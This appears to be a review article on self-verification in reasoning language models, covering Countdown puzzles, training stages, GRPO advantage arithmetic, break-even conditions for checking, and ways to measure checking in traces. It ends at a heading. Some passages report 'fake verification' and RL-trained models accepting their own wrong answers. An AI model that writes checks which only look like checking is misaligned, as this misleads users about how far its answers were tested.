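# Self-verification in reasoning language models and whether it can be taught before reinforcement learning

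## What self-verification is and how reasoning models are trained

Self-verification is a language model's checking of its own steps or answers. It is common in reasoning models, which write out long working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. One recorded chain of thought is called a trace. Developers train these models largely through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Some models already check their work before RL and others hardly do, so researchers have asked whether self-verification can be taught beforehand and whether doing so is worthwhile.

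Much of the research uses a number puzzle called Countdown, after the television game show. The solver gets a few numbers, usually three or four, and a target, and must combine the numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach the target. No number may appear twice. Some studies require every number to appear, while others, such as Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SkillFactory*, let the solver leave some out. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, give the example of 25, 30, 3 and 4 with target 32. An invented trace for it might run like this:

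| Words in the trace | What they do |
|---|---|
| 25 + 30 − 3 × 4 = 55 − 12 = 43. | Make a first attempt |
| 43 is not 32. It is too high. | Verify: compare the result with the target |
| Drop that and start from the difference of the two big numbers. | Backtrack: abandon the attempt |
| 30 − 25 = 5, then 5 + 3 = 8, then 8 × 4 = 32. | Correct: put a right answer in place of the wrong one |
| 32 is the target, and each number appears once. | Verify again; the answer stands |

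Countdown is well suited to studying self-verification because checking an answer takes much less work than finding one. Four numbers, each used once, give 7,680 ways to write an expression (24 orders, 64 choices of operations, 5 ways to place the brackets), though many of these are equivalent. Testing one takes three operations and a comparison. Sprague and colleagues expect verification to help most on tasks with this asymmetry.

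### What counts as self-verification

A model verifies its own work when it checks a step or answer that it wrote and judges it right or wrong. It can do this in the middle of a trace or afterwards, when someone presents the finished solution and asks whether it is right. The model may redo a calculation, substitute a solution into the original equation, or compare a result with the conditions of the question.

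Comparing a result with the target and redoing the arithmetic catch different errors. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, only on Countdown. The paper includes a trace in which the model tries to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40. It tries five combinations, marking the first four "(not 28)" and the last, 40 × 14 / 20, "(this works)". All five verdicts are right, but the first line gives 40 − 14 − 20 as −10, when the value is 6. The model compared the written result with the target without checking the arithmetic, which did no harm here because neither −10 nor 6 is 28. In an example from *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026), training had reduced a model's working to almost nothing. The target was 406, and the model wrote 261 + 278 − 229 + 194 = 406,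 but the expression equals 504. Comparing the written result with the target would have passed this answer, and only redoing the sum would have exposed the error.

Backtracking means abandoning a line of work and returning to an earlier point or starting again. A model often backtracks because it has judged its work wrong, but it can also check a step and carry on, or drop an approach without testing anything. The labelling instructions in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) make the same distinction. A step counts as "Verify" if the model double-checks without leaving its path, and as "Backtrack" if it rejects the path and goes back. Many papers use "reflection" more broadly, for any text that re-examines earlier work. Sprague and colleagues use it more narrowly, for the evaluation of an answer, and call a fresh start "retrying". A count of reflections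 in one paper may therefore include restarts that another paper leaves out.

Self-correction requires a successful repair as well as a check. In the experiments of *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models judged their own answers and revised the ones they flagged, over several rounds. When each verdict came from a single query, the revisions made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Many checks also change nothing. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) classifies a check as corrective if it exposes an error and replaces it with something correct, and as confirmatory if it leaves the answer as it was ("I still get 70"), even when that answer is wrong.

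Repeated sampling can improve answers without any checking. The user samples many independent attempts and takes the most common answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that this raised the R1-Zero model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 77.9% to 86.7%. Because no attempt can draw on the others, many can reach the same dead end, whereas a check inside a trace can change the steps that follow.

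A short program that evaluates a Countdown expression also verifies answers, as does a second model trained to grade solutions, but both are separate from the model that wrote the answer. Papers on RL call the outside program "the verifier" and use the term "verifiable rewards", but neither term implies that the model being trained can verify anything. The program usually has access to the reference answer, which a model checking its own work does not.

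How often a model checks its work is also separate from how well it checks. A model could write "let me double-check" after every line and approve everything, or judge solutions accurately when asked but seldom check unprompted. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, use the term "fake verification" for text that looks like a check but has little effect on the final answer. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve mathematics problems, it got better at solving them, but its ability to judge its own solutions did not keep pace. According to *FABSVer* (2026), the typical fault is overconfidence, meaning that models trained by RL tend to accept their own wrong solutions. A rise in checking phrases during training is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the model has become better at finding its mistakes.

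A model can check an answer without writing the check out. Early in RL, the Qwen model that Gandhi and colleagues trained on Countdown wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried candidates one after another without comment and stopped at the right one. Stopping there implies some kind of test, which a search for checking phrases would miss.

Evidence for unspoken checks also comes from inside the network. Just before the Countdown model of Lee and colleagues wrote "this works" or "not 28", a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations) could predict which it would write with over 90% accuracy in all but the first few layers. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar signal in more general reasoning models. Stopping the model when the probe rated an answer as probably right reduced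 the number of tokens (the words and word-pieces that a model writes) by up to 24% with no loss of accuracy. Such a signal is a check only if the model uses it, and this reduction suggests that the models used it poorly. There is stronger evidence of use in the Countdown model, whose verification failed when Lee and colleagues switched off as few as three of its 576 attention heads. They also found similar components in the base model, before any RL.

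Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, tested for silent correction by planting an arithmetic error such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the trace and letting the model continue. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family gave the right final answer in 55–78% of cases while leaving the error in the trace, and openly corrected it in under 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error openly in 42.7% of cases and silently in 20.1%. Silent corrections still occurred when Phan and colleagues hid the question and left only the trace, which suggests that the model does not always ignore the trace and solve the problem afresh when it writes the answer. In traces without a planted error, a right answer followed wrong working in at most 1.9% of cases, so silent correction may matter much less in normal use than the planted-error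 results suggest.

### The stages of training

In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large and varied body of text, most of it from the web. At each position, training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. This stage uses most of the training compute, at least 90% of it for the open model family that *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) documents. The result is a base model, which continues text and has not been fine-tuned.

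Mid-training continues in much the same way on selected data: higher-quality web pages, mathematics, code, and questions with worked answers. In OLMo 2, it used 5–10% of the compute. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes this and defines it as any phase between pretraining and the later, narrower training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, treat it as a bridge to RL, keeping the pretraining objective but narrowing the data towards the kind of problem that RL will use.

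Any claim about where checking comes from depends on what data went into this stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose training stages are all public. The model was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then mid-trained on 100 billion, in a mix that deliberately included thinking traces. The base model had therefore already been trained on worked reasoning of the kind that later stages reward. If such a model checks its work before any fine-tuning, the habit may come from its data. Outsiders can't examine this for many other models because their developers released the weights but not the training text.

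Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce chosen example traces, written by people, by a stronger model, or by the model itself and then filtered. The model is still trained to predict the next token, so it learns to imitate the whole trace, including both useful and empty checks. A short round of SFT that gives a model some behaviour before RL begins is called priming. Gandhi and colleagues used 1,000 Countdown traces for priming. Some developers add another stage between SFT and RL. For Olmo 3, this was preference tuning, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses.

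The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. In this report, "RL" means this method. The model receives questions without worked solutions and samples its own attempts, called rollouts. A program gives a fixed reward when the answer is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero this way straight from a base model, with no SFT, using 32 questions at a time and 16 rollouts for each. It rewarded correct final answers and use of a required layout, but not the reasoning itself. The "aha moment" in that run was a sudden rise in the use of the word "wait", which the developers took as a sign of new reasoning habits.

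The same method can train a model to judge solutions. Chen and colleagues show the model a question and one of its own solutions, and reward it when its verdict matches the program's.

### How GRPO turns rewards into training

A reward has to become a change in the network, and the usual way of doing this is GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It scores each rollout against the others sampled for the same question. With G rollouts and rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

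$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the puzzle above, and two reach 32. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. (Dividing by seven instead of eight in the variance, as some software does, gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

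Training then makes the tokens of a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with limits on the size of each update. Unlike SFT, which gives every example the same positive weight, GRPO can make a rollout less likely, and it gives rare successes more weight. If only one attempt in eight had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, a weakness that *RePO* (2025) points out for tasks that are too easy or too hard. Gandhi and colleagues instead used PPO, an older method that trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going.

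In the basic form of GRPO, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. If the trace at the start of this section were one of the two successes, all its tokens would get +1.73, including those in the failed attempt that gave 43, the remark that 43 is not 32, the restart and the solution. The check would be reinforced because it is in a rollout that succeeded. If none of the eight rollouts contains a check, training on this question has no check to reinforce.

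This reasoning for teaching verification early leaves three open questions. The first is whether early checking causes the later gains from RL. Qwen-2.5-3B, which checked its work from the start, improved far more on Countdown than Llama-3.2-3B under identical training, but the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways. The second is whether developers can teach the habit before RL, through pretraining data, example traces or practice at judging answers. If they can, the third is whether the checks help the model reach correct answers or the model only learns to write sentences that look like checking.

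## When checking its own steps makes a model more accurate

When a model reviews its answer, it may correct a wrong answer or change a right one to a wrong one. Whether reviewing raises accuracy depends on how often each happens and on how many answers were right beforehand. The effect is easiest to calculate when the model finishes its answer before reviewing it, then keeps or replaces it.

### Checking a whole answer

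Suppose that a share *a* of first answers is right, and that the review breaks a share *b* of those and repairs a share *c* of the wrong ones. Accuracy after the review is

$$a(1-b) + (1-a)c$$

If *a* = 0.70, *b* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.10, the right answers that survive checking make up 0.686 of the total and the repairs add 0.03, so accuracy rises only to 0.716. The repair rate is five times the breakage rate, but it applies only to the 30% of answers that were wrong at first. Small values of *b* and *c* are realistic, since many checks leave the answer unchanged.

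Reviewing pays only if repairs outnumber breakages, which requires

$$c > \frac{a}{1-a}\,b$$

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that this requirement rises steeply as first answers become more accurate. The multiplier *a*/(1−*a*) is 3 when 75% of first answers are right and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a review that breaks more than one in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one. The review in the example above raises accuracy for a model that starts below 83.3% and lowers it for one that starts higher.

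If the review is repeated, with each round seeing only the latest answer and *b* and *c* staying fixed, accuracy converges to the same figure, *c*/(*b*+*c*). *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives this result in slightly different notation. Here, ten rounds raise accuracy from 0.70 to about 0.80, still short of the limit of 0.833, and lower a starting accuracy of 0.95 towards that limit.

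In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to revise its own answers to 200 grade-school mathematics problems without outside feedback. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide when revision should stop, accuracy rose to 97.5%. The first round without feedback took GPT-4 from 191 right answers to 183. It must have changed at least eight right answers to wrong ones, as Reitich notes, and had only nine wrong answers to correct.

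Later results are mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports consistent gains from repeated revision for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, though the gains shrink over successive rounds. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models on reading comprehension, grade-school mathematics and causal inference. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task.

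Two of Zhang's cases show how much a model's initial accuracy affects the result of revision. Llama-3.1-8B first answered 17.4% of the mathematics problems correctly. Revision corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made 19% of its right answers wrong, raising accuracy by 25.5 points. Llama-3.1-70B first answered 89% of the reading questions correctly. Revision also corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made only 5.4% of its right answers wrong, yet accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

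Some apparent repairs may not involve reasoning. If the scoring program cannot read the first answer but can read the second, it records a repair even when the content has not changed. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) found that such cases, rather than real changes in content, accounted for nearly all of the swing in accuracy it studied. A very low starting score, like that of Llama-3.1-8B, is a reason to look for this effect.

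### Checking each step

Reasoning models also check their work partway through, when a mistake is easier to undo. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) analysed a simple version of this in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*. In their version, a problem takes n steps, and each step the model proposes is right with probability μ. The model either accepts the step and moves on, or rejects it and samples another from the same point. A single accepted mistake makes the final answer wrong.

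The verdict can fail in two ways. The false rejection rate e− is the share of right steps that the model rejects, and the false acceptance rate e+ is the share of wrong steps that it accepts. (The paper's formal definitions read more like joint probabilities, for instance of proposing a wrong step and accepting it. Its formula for the rejection probability works only with the shares given here.) Each proposal then ends in one of three ways:

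| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Right and accepted | μ(1 − e−) |
| Wrong and accepted | (1 − μ)e+ |
| Rejected | μe− + (1 − μ)(1 − e+) |

A rejection returns the model to the same point with the same chances, so it has no effect on which kind of step finally gets through. The chance that an accepted step is right is therefore

$$\frac{\mu(1-e_-)}{\mu(1-e_-) + (1-\mu)e_+}$$

Checking helps if this exceeds μ, the chance without a check. Dividing both sides by μ and multiplying out gives 1 − e− > μ(1 − e−) + (1 − μ)e+. Subtracting μ(1 − e−) from both sides gives (1 − μ)(1 − e−) > (1 − μ)e+, and so e− + e+ < 1. When the sum is exactly 1, checking makes no difference, so Yu and colleagues' condition for accuracy at least as high as before is e− + e+ ≤ 1. A check that accepts steps at random has a sum of 1. Any check better than random therefore raises accuracy, provided the other assumptions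 hold.

The same result is easier to use as odds. Without a check, the odds that a step is right are μ to 1 − μ, and checking multiplies them by (1 − e−)/e+. With μ = 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1. A check with e− = 0.1 and e+ = 0.3 triples them to 27 to 1, so 96.4% of accepted steps are right. A check with e− = 0.6 and e+ = 0.5 lowers them to 7.2 to 1, so 87.8% of accepted steps are right.

Over ten steps these differences compound. The expected number of proposals on the way to a correct answer is n divided by the chance that a proposal is accepted, μ(1 − e−) + (1 − μ)e+.

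| e− | e+ | Accepted steps that are right | Accuracy over ten steps | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | No check | 0.900 | 0.349 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.964 | 0.695 | 11.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.984 | 0.854 | 15.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.878 | 0.272 | 24.4 |

The check in the second row misses three mistakes in ten, yet it doubles accuracy with about a fifth more work. The check in the last row more than doubles the work and lowers accuracy.

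The condition e− + e+ < 1 does not depend on how good the model already is, unlike the break-even point for whole answers. This is because the scheme replaces a rejected step with a new one that is right with probability μ, so a stronger model also makes better repairs. Revising a finished answer does not guarantee this, because the model may do much worse on the second attempt than on the first.

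### Why false rejections cost more under a limit

With unlimited attempts, the third row of the table does better than the second. It has the same two error rates, swapped, and accepts fewer wrong steps. But it also rejects 36% of proposed steps, compared with 16% in the second row, and most of the steps it rejects are correct.

A tight limit on attempts reverses the order. Suppose the model must finish ten steps within 12 attempts. It then succeeds with probability 0.49 using the check with few false rejections (e− = 0.1, e+ = 0.3) and 0.12 using the stricter check, which is well below the 0.349 it achieves with no check. With 15 attempts, the probabilities for the two checks are 0.68 and 0.45. The stricter check does better only when the limit is at least 18 attempts.

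A false rejection wastes an attempt, whereas a false acceptance ruins the answer but uses no extra tokens. A higher false acceptance rate (e+) actually shortens the expected run. Yu and colleagues conclude that a high false rejection rate (e−) is the worse fault when computation is limited. Computation is always limited for language models, both in use and during RL.

### When to go back further

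Resampling the current step cannot help if the mistake lies in an earlier one. Yu and colleagues therefore also analysed a search that traces back to earlier steps. The model gets *m* attempts at a step. If it rejects all of them, it also rejects the previous step and returns to the point before that step.

Whether tracing back helps also depends on *f*, the probability that the model rejects a proposal when its earlier work already contains a mistake. On sufficiently long problems, tracing back beats plain resampling if two conditions hold. The first is that *f* exceeds the probability of rejection when the earlier work is sound, since otherwise a run of rejections doesn't indicate an earlier mistake. The second is that *m* exceeds the average number of attempts the model needs to produce a step it accepts when the earlier work is sound. If *m* is lower, the model abandons good work too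 often.

In an example from the paper, μ = 0.8, e− = 0.3, e+ = 0.2 and f = 0.8. The model rejects 40% of proposed steps when its work so far is correct and 80% after a mistake. Without tracing back, each extra step multiplies accuracy by 0.933, so accuracy falls towards zero as problems get longer. With two to four attempts per step, accuracy levels off. On short problems, tracing back can lower accuracy.

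This method suits Sudoku better than multiplication, because a wrong number in Sudoku tends to produce a visible clash in some row, column or block, so later rejections point to an earlier mistake. In multiplication, only redoing the earlier steps would expose a wrong running total.

### Limited retries and repeated mistakes

The analysis assumes unlimited, independent retries. Checking can still help when retries are limited, as long as the model continues after reaching the limit. If the model may retry each step once and must accept the second attempt unchecked, the chance of a right step rises by μ(1 − μ)(1 − e− − e+), which is positive under the same condition as before. With e− = 0.1 and e+ = 0.3, this single retry raises the chance of getting all ten steps right to 0.62, most of the way to the 0.695 reached with unlimited retries.

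If the run ends when the retries run out, the loss is larger. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the reliability of this version. For the same check, the formula gives a reliability of 0.12 with one attempt per step, 0.54 with two and 0.67 with three. More retries make the model less likely to run out, but they don't make the steps it accepts more likely to be correct. For 90% reliability over ten steps, no more than about 1% of accepted steps can be wrong, however many retries the model has, and in this example 3.6% are wrong.

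The assumption that each retry is a fresh attempt is harder to defend. Retries help only if they are right more often than the rejected steps. In the example, 56% of rejected steps were right (0.09 out of 0.16). With one unchecked retry, checking would therefore stop improving accuracy if the model's accuracy on second attempts fell from 90% to 56%.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the same comparison for whole answers and shows how small the gain can be. Replacing every answer that a detector flagged produced 8 more correct answers on 1,319 questions. The best policy, which used further evidence to choose between the old answer and the new one, produced 15 more, raising accuracy from 27.82% to 28.96%. That difference was not statistically significant.

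Models repeat their mistakes. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, sampled independent answers to competition mathematics problems from two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and 47% of the wrong answers repeated an earlier wrong answer to the same problem. On a set of programming tasks, more than three quarters of the failed programs produced exactly the same output as an earlier failure. Across three benchmarks, models that were shown a previous wrong answer still repeated it 62.8% of the time without feedback and 35.9% of the time with feedback from an outside checker.

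Something similar happens within a single trace. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes a model that derived the same wrong condition two or three more times, reaching the same contradiction each time, before identifying the mistake.

Part of the pattern comes from the difficulty of the problem, not from any effect of the earlier attempt. In one of the arithmetic tests by Liu and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model solved 14% of six-digit multiplications in base 7 on the first attempt and 84% within 32 attempts. If the model had had a 14% chance on every attempt at every problem, it would have solved over 99% within 32 attempts, so some problems were evidently much harder for it than others. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved no base-7 multiplications of seven or more digits in 32 attempts, so no check could have helped it.

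An answer that passes only after many failures also deserves less trust. With e− = 0.1 and e+ = 0.3, the steps that the check accepts are right 96% of the time when μ = 0.9, but only 56% when μ = 0.3. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found in practice that the more samples a problem needed before one passed, the larger the share of passing answers that were wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) penalized false acceptances, such as programs that pass their tests but contain subtle bugs, and found that further sampling soon brought diminishing returns and then losses.

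Yu and colleagues treat this problem in an appendix, where μ may fall and e− may rise with each rejected attempt. They could not find a simple exact condition, but they proved one that is sufficient:

$$\frac{e_-}{k(1-\mu)} + e_+ < 1$$

Here μ and e− are the values at the first attempt, e+ is the highest value at any attempt, and k is the smallest ratio between successive attempts' chances of proposing and accepting a right step. With μ = 0.9 and e+ = 0.3, the condition requires e− to be below 0.07, even if the chances do not decline (k = 1). The check with e− = 0.1 fails this condition, yet it doubles accuracy when the chances do not decline. A check that fails the condition can therefore still improve accuracy, but the proof does not guarantee that it will.

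### Experiments on very small transformers

To test the analysis, Yu and colleagues trained transformers with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters from scratch, each on either multiplication or Sudoku, without any natural language. In multiplication, each step moves part of the product into a running total, so 47 × 36 + 0 becomes 47 × 30 + 282 and then 47 × 0 + 1692. A correct step leaves the value of the expression unchanged. In Sudoku, a step fills in some of the blank cells.

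The models first learned from worked solutions. Each model then generated its own steps, and a rule-based program labelled them right or wrong. The model learned to predict these labels while continuing to train on the same worked solutions. Some models learned to give one label for the whole step, which Yu and colleagues call binary verification. Others learned detailed verification, which gives a label for each small calculation or Sudoku cell. The table shows accuracy on the harder problems within the range of the training data: products of numbers with up to six to eight digits, and Sudoku grids with 36 to 53 blanks.

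| Model and labels | Never trained to verify | Trained to verify, checking off | Checking on | With tracing back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M, multiplication, binary | 2.0% | 52.7% | 44.6% | 35.5% |
| 4M, multiplication, binary | 37.3% | 56.9% | 62.2% | 53.0% |
| 16M, multiplication, binary | 65.9% | 65.2% | 76.7% | 74.9% |
| 4M, Sudoku, binary | 3.3% | 40.9% | 46.3% | 53.3% |
| 4M, Sudoku, detailed | 3.3% | 5.2% | 16.9% | 45.7% |
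| 16M, Sudoku, detailed | 48.8% | 46.9% | 57.9% | 70.7% |

Learning to verify often made a model better at solving problems even when it did no checking during the test. The smallest multiplication model's accuracy rose from 2.0% to 52.7%. Of the 12 models trained to verify, nine improved on at least one level of difficulty and got worse on none. Yu and colleagues suggest that predicting the verification labels acts as a regulariser, pushing the network towards internal representations that are also useful for solving.

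The additional passes over the worked solutions may also have contributed, but they cannot account for the largest gain on their own, because the 1M model with detailed labels had the same solutions mixed into its training and reached only 2.2%. The longer labels may have been too much for such a small network. Later work, including the study by Chen, Wang and colleagues, trained far larger models on verdicts.

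Turning on the checks raised accuracy on these problems by 3 to 12 points for every 4M and 16M model. Tracing back raised accuracy much further in Sudoku but lowered it in multiplication, in line with the analysis. Yu and colleagues trained each configuration once and report no error bars, so differences of a point or two mean little.

The 1M multiplication model met the condition e− + e+ < 1, but checking its steps lowered its accuracy by 8.1 points. It rejected 37.6% of right steps and accepted 3.8% of wrong ones, for a sum of 0.41. Checking probably hurt because the model's retries were not independent of its earlier attempts. Yu and colleagues counted errors only on first attempts because a model could get stuck at one point and repeat the same error many times. They also ran the verdicts without randomness, so a model that wrongly rejected a step would reject it again whenever it proposed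 the same step from the same point. After 64 steps, the model had to continue without checks. The condition is therefore a poor guide when false rejections tend to repeat.

### How RL changed the checks

Yu and colleagues next trained the models with GRPO, modified so that it did not reinforce rejected steps. Without this change, some models came to rely too heavily on retries. RL improved accuracy by at least 3 points in 24 of 42 comparisons on the harder problems within the training range. On problems beyond that range, it improved accuracy by at least 1 point in only 8 of 42 comparisons.

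RL did little to improve the verdicts. In the 4M multiplication model with binary labels, false rejections on the harder problems fell from 23.6% to 1.8%, but false acceptances rose from 2.4% to 55.5%. (One sentence in the paper swaps the symbols e− and e+, but its definitions and data agree on this direction.) Before RL, an accepting verdict multiplied the odds that a step was right by about 32; afterwards, by less than 2. Accuracy still rose from 62.2% to 77.0%, mainly because the model proposed better steps. With checking off, it rose even more, from 56.9% to 73.6%.

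The same trade-off was common elsewhere, with false acceptances rising in 20 of the 25 cases where false rejections fell by more than 5 points. The harm false rejections do under a limit explains why RL would favour this change. The change is also easy to learn. Yu and colleagues note that adjusting a few parameters in the output layer is enough to make a model more lenient.

Larger models do not necessarily change in the same way. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) inserted errors into a language model's reasoning and counted how often the model then wrote "Wait". After RL, it did so after 73.7% of passages with an error, up from 47.1%, and after 25.4% of passages without one, up from 19.9%. The model questioned its steps more often overall and also became better at telling wrong steps from right ones. However, writing "Wait" is not the same as rejecting a step, so this result is only loosely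 comparable to the one for smaller models.

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues let the models leave the check blank and measured how often they filled it in. This depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. RL made the 4M multiplication model check frequently at a temperature of 1.25, especially on long problems, but checking stayed rare at a temperature of 1. At a higher temperature, a retry is more likely to differ from the step it replaces, and a check that leads to the same step again earns no reward.

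The error rates also affected whether the model kept checking its steps during RL. In one test, Yu and colleagues replaced the 4M model's verdicts with correct ones, then added false rejections and false acceptances at fixed rates. With both rates at 10%, the model was checking 59.8% of its steps after 25 epochs of RL. With false rejections at 40% and false acceptances still at 10%, it stopped checking altogether, even though those rates add up to only 0.5 and checking would therefore have raised accuracy with unlimited fresh attempts.

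## How self-verification is detected and measured

Yu and colleagues could measure error rates directly because a program labelled every step their small transformers wrote. Language model traces have no such labels, and a check may be a sentence, a bare comparison or a computation that never appears in the text. Researchers have therefore devised several measures of self-verification, and the same trace can score high on one and zero on another.

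### Counting words

The simplest method is to search a trace for words that often introduce a check and count the matches. Zhang and colleagues used seven terms to split traces into separate lines of reasoning: "wait", "double-check", "alternatively", "make sure", "another way", "verify" and "to confirm". The list suits that purpose better than it suits counting checks, because "alternatively" and "another way" usually introduce a new approach rather than a check of the old one.

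"Wait" is ambiguous too. In a geometry trace printed in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, it introduces a new idea ("Wait, perhaps triangle ABD is similar to triangle ACB"), and the check starts only after that. The search would also miss the checks in the Countdown trace from Lee and colleagues, which gives its verdicts as "(not 28)" and "(this works)" and uses none of the seven terms.

A word count works best for comparing a model with earlier versions of itself, and only if the model's wording stays the same. The Qwen model that Gandhi and colleagues trained doesn't meet that condition, because it stopped commenting on its attempts during RL.

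### Labelling by a second model

A language model can classify traces by meaning instead of wording. Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini count the distinct occurrences of four behaviours in each trace: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Each behaviour had its own question with examples, such as "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22" for verification. The score is the average count per trace. They ran GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, which makes the counts repeatable but not necessarily accurate, and they report no comparison with human labels.

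Under this definition, every "(not 28)" is a verification, so a model that tries and rejects twenty combinations is counted as verifying twenty times. *Self-Verification Dilemma* uses a much narrower definition, in which GPT-5 labels a step as reflective only if it explicitly refers to the model's own reasoning, as in "I should check". Plain calculation does not qualify, and "(not 28)" probably would not either. GPT-5 then uses the neighbouring steps to decide whether a reflective step revises the strategy (a "rethink") or tests an earlier result (a "recheck"), and whether a recheck exposed a mistake. Two studies could therefore report very different amounts of checking in the same traces, even if neither made an error.

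Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, used GPT-4o to label whether each of nine behaviours was present in 15,282 traces from 15 models. None of the nine is verification itself. The closest is self-correction, which requires the model to revise an earlier step or claim, so the labels don't record checks that only confirm a step.

To validate the labels, Nyandwi and colleagues had three other models label 600 of the traces. They measured agreement with kappa, which discounts agreement that would arise by chance:

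$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share expected if each assigned its labels at random at its usual rate. Two judges that each assign a label to a random tenth of the traces agree 82% of the time, so raw agreement overstates how reliable the labels for rare behaviours are. For self-correction, κ between pairs of judges ranged from 0.53 to 0.82. Averaged over all behaviours, raw agreement was 84–89%, but κ was only 0.46–0.56. The researchers also checked 120 traces by hand for six behaviours each and agreed with GPT-4o on 95.1% of the 720 decisions.

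Judges with the same bias can agree and still be wrong. GPT-4o received the correct answer along with each trace, which could affect how it labels the reasoning. Nyandwi and colleagues flipped up to 20% of the labels at random and found that their main ranking of behaviours held, but this only shows that the ranking is robust to random mistakes, not to a consistent bias. Longer traces have more room for any behaviour, so the researchers also compared traces of similar length. Reasoning language models still corrected themselves more often than ordinary ones, except in the shortest group.

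Labelling with a large model is expensive, so *Self-Verification Dilemma* also trains a small classifier to spot the start of a recheck. It reached 97% accuracy on test sentences. Rechecks made up a quarter of the training data, and a classifier that always answered "no" would score 75% on a similar mix. GPT-5 supplied the labels, so the 97% measures how often the classifier agreed with GPT-5.

### Following the answer through the trace

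Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, found every point where a possible final answer appears in a trace and recorded whether the answer then changed. This method does not require deciding which sentences are checks. A language model reads the question and the trace line by line and lists the candidate answers. The model has to identify the requested quantity but does not have to solve the problem. A program then compares each candidate with the correct answer.

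Kang and colleagues call everything between two successive candidates a reflection, and label it by what happened to the answer:

| Earlier candidate | Later candidate | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Right | Corrective |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Neither |
| Right | Wrong | Neither |

If the correct answer is 15 and a model's successive candidates are 12, 12, 15, 15 and 15, three of the four reflections are confirmatory and one is corrective. The corrective share is only 25%, although the model did correct its answer. Each time a model restates a right answer, it adds another confirmatory reflection, so the corrective share depends partly on how long models continue after reaching the answer. Comparing the accuracy of the first candidate with that of the final answer avoids this problem, and Kang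 and colleagues report both figures. The difference is the share of answers that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong.

Human reviewers examined 100 traces and accepted 94% of the 426 extracted candidates, so most of the extracted answers were real, but this doesn't show how many the extractor missed. Kang and colleagues also ran two extractor models with two prompts each. All four versions gave a similar distribution for the position of the first candidate, though they may still have disagreed about individual traces.

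The method's main limitation is that it misses checks made before the first candidate answer. If a model corrects an arithmetic error before reaching that answer, the method records a right first answer and no correction. The step labels in *Self-Verification Dilemma* cover these earlier checks, but they depend on GPT-5 to decide whether a check exposed a mistake.

### Planting an error

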